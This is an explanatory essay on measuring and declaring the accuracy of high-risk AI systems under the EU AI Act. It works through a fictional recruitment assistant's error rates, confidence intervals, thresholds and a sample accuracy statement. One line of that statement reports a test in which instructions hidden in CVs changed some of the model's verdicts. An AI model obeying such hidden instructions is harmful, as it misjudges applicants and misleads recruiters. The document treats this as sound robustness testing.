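A more useful figure would be the error rate for named people, reported separately for public figures and private citizens. Private citizens are harder to test because there is no reference source, but a company could recruit volunteers to check answers about themselves. If it asked about 500 volunteers ten times each and 25 of the 5,000 answers were false, the error rate would be 0.5% of answers, but the errors could affect between 3 and 25 volunteers, or 0.6% to 5% of them. The company should report both the share of answers that are false and the share of people affected, and list serious false allegations separately. It also needs to report how often the system declines to answer.

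Time to correction would measure how well the company responds to requests. It should be measured from the day the request arrives until the statement stops appearing in tests, not until the company replies. Open cases must also count, because if a company fixes nine errors in five days each and leaves a tenth open for 200 days, the average for completed corrections is still five days.

Evaluations should report separate figures for correction and erasure. The ChatGPT taskforce noted that OpenAI steers people from correction to erasure, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. The difference may be small for a wrong birthday. But a man whom a chatbot confuses with a criminal may want it to give the right facts about him. Blocking his name would not do that, and it would also remove true information about him and perhaps about everyone else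 with that name.

The last thing to measure is recurrence, or how often the false statement returns after a correction. If it still appears in 1% of answers, a test of 20 questions will miss it 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), while a test of 300 will miss it 5% of the time. The questions should vary in wording and language, include misspelt names, and describe the person without naming them, because a filter that looks for an exact name may catch none of these. A firm that licenses its model should repeat the test after every update, since a new version may produce the same false statement again or a new one about the same person.

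## A worked example: declaring the accuracy of a recruitment assistant

A provider has to choose among these figures for a particular product. The following example, including every test result, is fictional. A software firm licenses a general-purpose model and sells it as a recruitment assistant. The assistant reads a CV and a job advert, indicates whether the applicant meets each requirement, and writes a short summary for the recruiter. It does not score or reject applicants.

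The assistant is still a high-risk system, because the European Commission's draft guidelines include systems that assess how well a candidate's profile fits the selection criteria. Giving a human recruiter the final say doesn't change the system's purpose, so it doesn't change the classification. A tool that only displays an unaltered employment history may not be high-risk. Selling the summary as a separate module wouldn't avoid the classification, however, because the Commission would treat linked modules as one system if together they influence the decision. Article 15 will therefore apply to the whole product from 2 December 2027.

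*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, by researchers in Maastricht and Tübingen, identifies four choices behind every accuracy figure: selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them on representative data, and setting a threshold. The researchers call these choices "techno-normative" because each takes technical skill but also settles which errors matter most and who bears the risk. Their example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They note that the same choices are often more complicated in other tasks, and recruitment is one of them.

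### Selecting the metrics

The firm collects 1,000 CVs and picks one job requirement at random for each. A panel of three recruiters decides whether the CV shows that the applicant meets it. The assistant then gives its verdicts:

| | Assistant says "met" | Assistant says "not met" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement met | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| Requirement not met | 20 | 580 | 600 |

The assistant is right in 930 cases, so its statistical accuracy is 93%. A program that always answered "not met" would get 60%. The assistant misses 12.5% of the requirements that applicants meet, but wrongly passes only 3.3% of those they don't.

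Most jobs have several requirements, so a qualified applicant has several chances to be wrongly marked "not met". Suppose an applicant meets all five requirements of a job, and the assistant misses each one independently with a probability of 12.5%. The chance that all five verdicts are correct is then 51% (0.875⁵), so about half of all such applicants would have at least one false "not met" in their file. The share is smaller if the errors cluster in certain CVs, but it can't fall below 12.5%.

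Statistical accuracy gives equal weight to overlooking a requirement that an applicant meets and passing one that the applicant doesn't meet, which is a value judgment. The first error may lose the applicant the job, while the second usually wastes some of the recruiter's time. But when a hospital hires nurses, wrongly passing an applicant on the nursing licence requirement could endanger patients.

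The firm could multiply each miss by a factor that reflects its greater harm. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* points out that this assumes both harms can be measured on one scale, which is ethically contested when one is a patient's death and the other a less efficient health service. In recruitment, the harms also fall on different people, since misses harm applicants and wrong passes harm the employers, who pay for the product. The firm therefore has a commercial reason to set the factor too low.

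Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) propose changing the law's wording to make providers think about this. Their study, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, was written for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung with support from the German AI Association. They want Article 15 to require "appropriate performance" instead of an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers would measure performance with metrics that suit the context, and Annex IV would change to match. They argue that accuracy can mislead when the event is rare, as with the cancer test that always gives a negative result, or when one kind of error does more harm than another. The accuracy of a credit-scoring model also does not show whether the model discriminates.

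The new wording would make it harder to declare only the 93% figure. But it would change less than it seems to, because the Commission's standardisation request already defines accuracy as the capability to perform the task. It would also leave the word "appropriate", which is harder to interpret, unchanged. It is also not obvious which metrics are better. For translation, Hacker and colleagues recommend BLEU, along with measures of similarity in meaning and human evaluation, but BLEU can give a high score to a sentence that reverses a legal duty.

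### Balancing them

The firm can trade one kind of error for the other. If it tells the model to accept weaker evidence, "ran a ward of 20 beds" may count as proof of management experience. It tests this lenient setting on the same CVs:

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Met requirements missed | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 25 of 400 (6.3%) |
| Unmet requirements passed | 20 of 600 (3.3%) | 80 of 600 (13.3%) |
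| Statistical accuracy | 93.0% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| F2 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

F1 and F2 belong to one family of metrics that combine precision and recall:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × TP / [(1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP]

The strict setting scores higher on F1, and the lenient one scores higher on F2. The F2 formula weights a miss (FN) four times as heavily as a wrong pass (FP), although people usually describe it as giving recall twice the importance of precision. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* notes more generally that the effect of β is not linear, so an auditor can't easily work out from the score what values the developer had in mind.

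A weighted count of errors is easier to argue about. If a miss is U times as bad as a wrong pass, the strict setting gives a weighted count of 50U + 20 and the lenient one 25U + 80. The lenient setting is better once U exceeds 2.4. The firm can ask employers and staff representatives whether overlooking a requirement that someone meets is more than 2.4 times as bad as passing one that someone doesn't.

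The provider can also report the two error rates side by side without combining them. Annex IV expressly requires separate figures only for groups of people, but the Maastricht and Tübingen researchers think the same reasoning applies to metrics. They add that the provider must still make the choice later, when it decides how high each rate may be.

The summaries need separate figures. The panel checks 200 of them claim by claim and finds that the CVs support 2,328 of 2,400 claims (97%). It also lists 1,600 facts that a recruiter would need, and the summaries omit 160 of them (10%). Fifty-four summaries (27%) contain at least one unsupported claim, and four summaries (2%) contain an invented qualification. The invented qualifications are the most serious errors in the test, but removing them would raise the share of supported claims only from 97.0% to 97.2%.

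Finally, the firm runs the strict setting four more times on every CV. In 900 of the 1,000 cases, all five verdicts agree, and 880 of those are right. The firm then builds a cautious mode that shows "unclear" when the five runs disagree and leaves the recruiter to judge the requirement. In this mode, the assistant answers 90% of the questions and gets 97.8% of those right. The 20 remaining errors are the same in every run, so more repetition would not reveal them.

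### Measuring on representative data

Another 1,000 CVs would give a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval shows how much of this is down to luck. If the firm repeated the test many times with fresh CVs from the same population, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Wilson's formula for the two ends of the interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

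Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 930 right answers out of 1,000, the interval runs from 91.2% to 94.4%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same result here, but it is unreliable for small tests and high scores. For 100 right answers out of 100, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 96.3% to 100%.

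The formula assumes independent cases, which is why the firm tested one requirement per CV. Testing five requirements on each of 200 CVs would have been cheaper, but one badly scanned page can spoil all five verdicts. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between verdicts on the same CV, 1,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 556 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 90.6% and 94.8%. Melanoma researchers have a similar problem with several photographs of one patient. A common way to estimate an interval is bootstrapping, and it can deal with linked verdicts too:

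1. Draw 200 CVs at random from the 200, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the accuracy on all the verdicts for those CVs.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

None of this helps if the test CVs differ from the customer's. The interval covers chance variation in which CVs were sampled, but not this mismatch, mistakes by the panel, or a later change of model.

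A test measures accuracy less precisely for a small group than for the whole test set. In the firm's test set, 100 CVs come from applicants who trained outside the EU, and the assistant is right on 85 of them. The interval for this group is 76.7% to 90.7%, more than four times as wide as the one for the whole test set. For the other 900 CVs, accuracy is 93.9%, with an interval of 92.1% to 95.3%. The two groups' intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

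Even the 85% overstates how well the assistant performs for these applicants. Of the 40 requirements they met, it missed 13 (32.5%), compared with 37 of 360 (10.3%) for everyone else. With only 40 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 20% and 48%. Just to estimate the group's accuracy to within three points either way, the firm would need about 540 CVs from this group.

The cautious mode helps these applicants, but it also makes them wait for a recruiter more often than everyone else. It answers 78 of their 100 questions and gets 73 of those right, or 93.6%. The other 22% go to a recruiter, compared with under 9% of everyone else's questions.

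Developers usually build a test set by stratified sampling, which keeps the shares of chosen properties the same as in the full data, but this gets difficult with several properties at once. Two sexes, three age bands, two places of training and five languages make 60 combinations, so 1,000 CVs leave about 17 for each on average, and far fewer for the rare ones. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, developers often settle for matching each property separately. The test set may then have the right number of women, older people and foreign-trained applicants but almost no older, foreign-trained women, and nobody would notice if the assistant failed them. The choice of properties to match therefore determines which applicants' errors the test reveals, and less obvious properties, such as the file format of a CV, can matter too.

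The test's mix of met and unmet requirements also has to resemble the customer's. Applicants in the test met 40% of the requirements. If a customer's applicants met 70%, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 90.3%. If they met only 10%, accuracy would be 95.8%, but about a quarter of the "met" verdicts would be wrong, compared with 5% in the test.

### When is 93% "appropriate"?

The Act doesn't give a number, so the firm needs something to compare 93% with. The most developed proposal comes from Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project.) It starts from the "state of the art" in Recital 74 and works like this:

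1. The minimum is the average accuracy of people who do the same task.
2. If a conventional technical system that beats people is already in common use, its accuracy is the minimum instead.
3. Other AI systems count as well once they are state of the art. Their level must have been established for a reasonable period and must not be exceptional, so that one brilliant product doesn't make all its rivals unlawful overnight.
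4. A system that reaches the minimum could enjoy a presumption of conformity.
5. A system that falls short may still be allowed if its provider proves that the benefits to society outweigh the added risk.

Schnurr considers whether AI systems should have to outperform people, since these systems bring new risks such as opacity. He decides against it because such different risks and benefits are hard to offset against each other, and because the recital refers to the state of the art, not an improvement on it.

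To apply this, the firm has ten recruiters who were not on the panel judge the same 1,000 cases:

| | Accuracy | Met requirements missed | Unmet requirements passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, strict | 93.0% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Assistant, lenient | 89.5% | 6.3% | 13.3% |
| Average recruiter | 91.0% | 8.0% | 9.7% |
| Best recruiter | 95.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The strict setting passes Schnurr's test on statistical accuracy and the lenient one fails, but the results reverse when the measure is the share of met requirements missed. If the assistant has to match the average recruiter on both kinds of error, neither setting is good enough. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* asks whether the yardstick should be the average person or the best one, whether every group has to clear the threshold, and what to do about uncertainty. Uncertainty matters here because the strict setting's interval starts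 at 91.2%, barely above the recruiters' average. With the cheaper design of 200 CVs, it would have started below that average.

In its cautious mode, the assistant misses 15 of the 400 met requirements outright and leaves another 65 to the recruiter. Even if recruiters got a quarter of the unclear cases wrong, the assistant and recruiter together would miss about 7.8%, slightly fewer than the average recruiter alone, and would wrongly pass only about 2.3%. The firm therefore makes the cautious mode the default. Schnurr likewise regards a measure of uncertainty for each output as a safeguard. The test is too small to settle the matter for foreign-trained applicants.

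Matching the average recruiter is a sensible minimum, but there are reasons to want more. Recruiters make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one of them overlooks may succeed with another employer, but if many employers use the same assistant, it may overlook her everywhere. Recruiters may also share a prejudice, which a system that only matches them would repeat.

The state of the art is harder to use as a yardstick. Rival firms test on their own CVs, so their 94% can't be compared with this firm's 93%. Schnurr would tie his "reasonable period" to the typical lifetime of a product, so it may be very short for language models. If makers replace their models every few months, a level of accuracy could be out of date before it counts as established.

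The remaining risk still has to be assessed. Where people can't measure accuracy by accepted criteria, or a task is entirely new, Schnurr suggests that a system should be accurate enough to avoid causing risks to its intended users. This wording doesn't suit a recruitment assistant, because the users are recruiters and the people at risk are applicants. It would be better to ask how many qualified people lose a fair chance. Suppose 20 of the applicants for a job meet all five requirements. If misses were independent, about ten of them would get at least one false "not met" from the strict setting, and between three and four would get one from the cautious mode. How much harm this does depends on whether the recruiter rejects them immediately or opens the CV. The system's role can therefore affect what level of accuracy is appropriate, even though human involvement doesn't affect whether the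 system is high-risk.

### Would a fixed threshold be better?

Schnurr objects that a single accuracy threshold for all high-risk systems, such as "at least 95%", would either block useful products or, if it were lenient, fail to protect anyone. He prefers separate standards for each area of risk, with agreed metrics, test data and possibly thresholds. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* goes further, saying that uniform thresholds "cannot work" because uses vary so much. It also argues that standards bodies are unlikely to settle the matter, because they usually avoid hard questions of value and there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates.

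A firm can also easily game a threshold if it chooses its own test. If the firm added 500 trivial requirements, such as "gives a telephone number", and the assistant got them all right, accuracy would rise from 93% to 95.3% without any improvement in the product.

The argument for a fixed limit is that without one, the provider chooses both the test and the passing score. A limit that covered only recruitment, used a shared and secret test set, and applied to each kind of error would avoid most of the objections. Somebody would still have to decide how many missed applicants are tolerable. Hacker and colleagues propose to remove employment from the Act's high-risk list and regulate it in a separate directive on AI at work, partly because the Act's legal basis excludes rules on employees' rights and interests. EU procedure would then require consulting employers' associations and trade unions.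 This would give the people affected by the errors some say in the limit, although that isn't why Hacker and colleagues propose the directive.

### A sample accuracy statement

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The table gives possible wording for the fictional assistant and the status of each line. "Required" means required by Article 13(3), which leaves the choice of metrics to the provider.

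| Text in the instructions | Status |
|---|---|
| The assistant judges whether a CV shows that an applicant meets each requirement of a job, and summarises the CV. It supports trained recruiters. Do not use it to reject applicants automatically. | Required: intended purpose |
| Cautious mode (default): it answers 90% of questions, and 97.8% of those answers are correct. It leaves the rest to you. | Accuracy required; share answered is good practice |
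| Standard mode: 93.0% of verdicts are correct (930 of 1,000). | Required: accuracy level and metric |
| The 95% confidence interval for standard mode is 91.2% to 94.4%. | Good practice |
| Standard mode misses 12.5% of the requirements that applicants meet and wrongly passes 3.3% of those they do not meet. | Good practice |
| For applicants who trained outside the EU, 85% of verdicts in standard mode are correct (interval 76.7% to 90.7%). It missed 13 of 40 requirements that they met. Check every "not met" for these applicants. | Group figure required "when appropriate"; the rest is good practice |
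| The CV supports 97% of the claims in summaries. 27% of summaries contain an unsupported claim, and 2% an invented qualification. | Accuracy of summaries required; breakdown is good practice |
| Summaries leave out 10% of relevant facts. | Good practice |
| When we ran the same CV five times in standard mode, 10% of verdicts changed at least once. | Robustness required; this measure is the provider's choice |
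| We hid instructions to the model in 200 CVs. Six of them changed a verdict. | Cybersecurity required; this measure is the provider's choice |
| Expect lower accuracy with scanned CVs (88% in our test) and where most applicants are well qualified. | Required: circumstances that affect accuracy |
| We tested CVs in five languages from 12 employers. Three recruiters decided the correct answers. | Information on test data required "when appropriate"; the rest is good practice |
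| On the same CVs, ten recruiters averaged 91.0% and missed 8.0% of met requirements. | Good practice |
| We will repeat these tests before we change the model, and send you the new figures. | Information on updates required; the promise to retest is good practice |

A firm that wanted to disclose as little as possible could leave out the miss rates and argue that 93% is a level of accuracy with a metric. The word "complete" makes this risky, because a recruiter who reads only the 93% would have no reason to suspect that the assistant misses one in eight of the requirements that candidates meet.

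A busy recruiter may not read 14 lines either. The instruction to check every "not met" verdict for foreign-trained applicants would be more useful on the screen, next to the verdict, than in a manual.

### What the firm needs from the model's maker

The firm can measure every figure in the statement by running its own product. It needs the maker of the underlying model to explain the figures and to keep them true:

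| What the firm needs | Why | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the model in recruitment | Without it there is no lawful product | The maker may exclude high-risk uses |
| Known weaknesses and relevant facts about the training data | To find out why the assistant misses foreign qualifications | The maker may give only general descriptions |
| A fixed version and notice of changes | The declared figures apply to one version | The maker may withdraw the version at short notice |
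| Access for testing, including to the old version after a change | To compare the two versions | The contract may not provide for it |

Hacker and colleagues heard about this problem repeatedly in their interviews. As they read the original Act, a company that supplied only a model had no duty under Article 25(2) to cooperate with the firm that built a high-risk system on it. Article 25(4) required the two to sign an agreement, but the authorities could punish them only for failing to sign one. If the supplier then gave poor information, the firm would have had to sue it for breach of contract, possibly abroad. A small firm could hardly afford that, and a large supplier might refuse to do business with one.

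They proposed to extend the duty to cooperate to makers of general-purpose models, unless a maker explicitly prohibits high-risk uses. The maker would have to provide enough documentation to assess accuracy, information about known limitations and training data that matters for bias, and reasonable access for testing. The 2026 amendment to Article 25 partly achieves this. But it does not give a small firm more bargaining power, and the parties can still dispute what information is necessary.

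Hacker and colleagues also want companies that modify a model to have the right to test the original on inputs they choose. This right would help here if the firm had trained the model further on past hiring decisions. The firm could test the original on the 40 requirements that foreign-trained applicants met. If the original also missed about 13, the weakness was probably there from the start. If it missed only four, the more likely cause is the firm's own training, which the firm can change.
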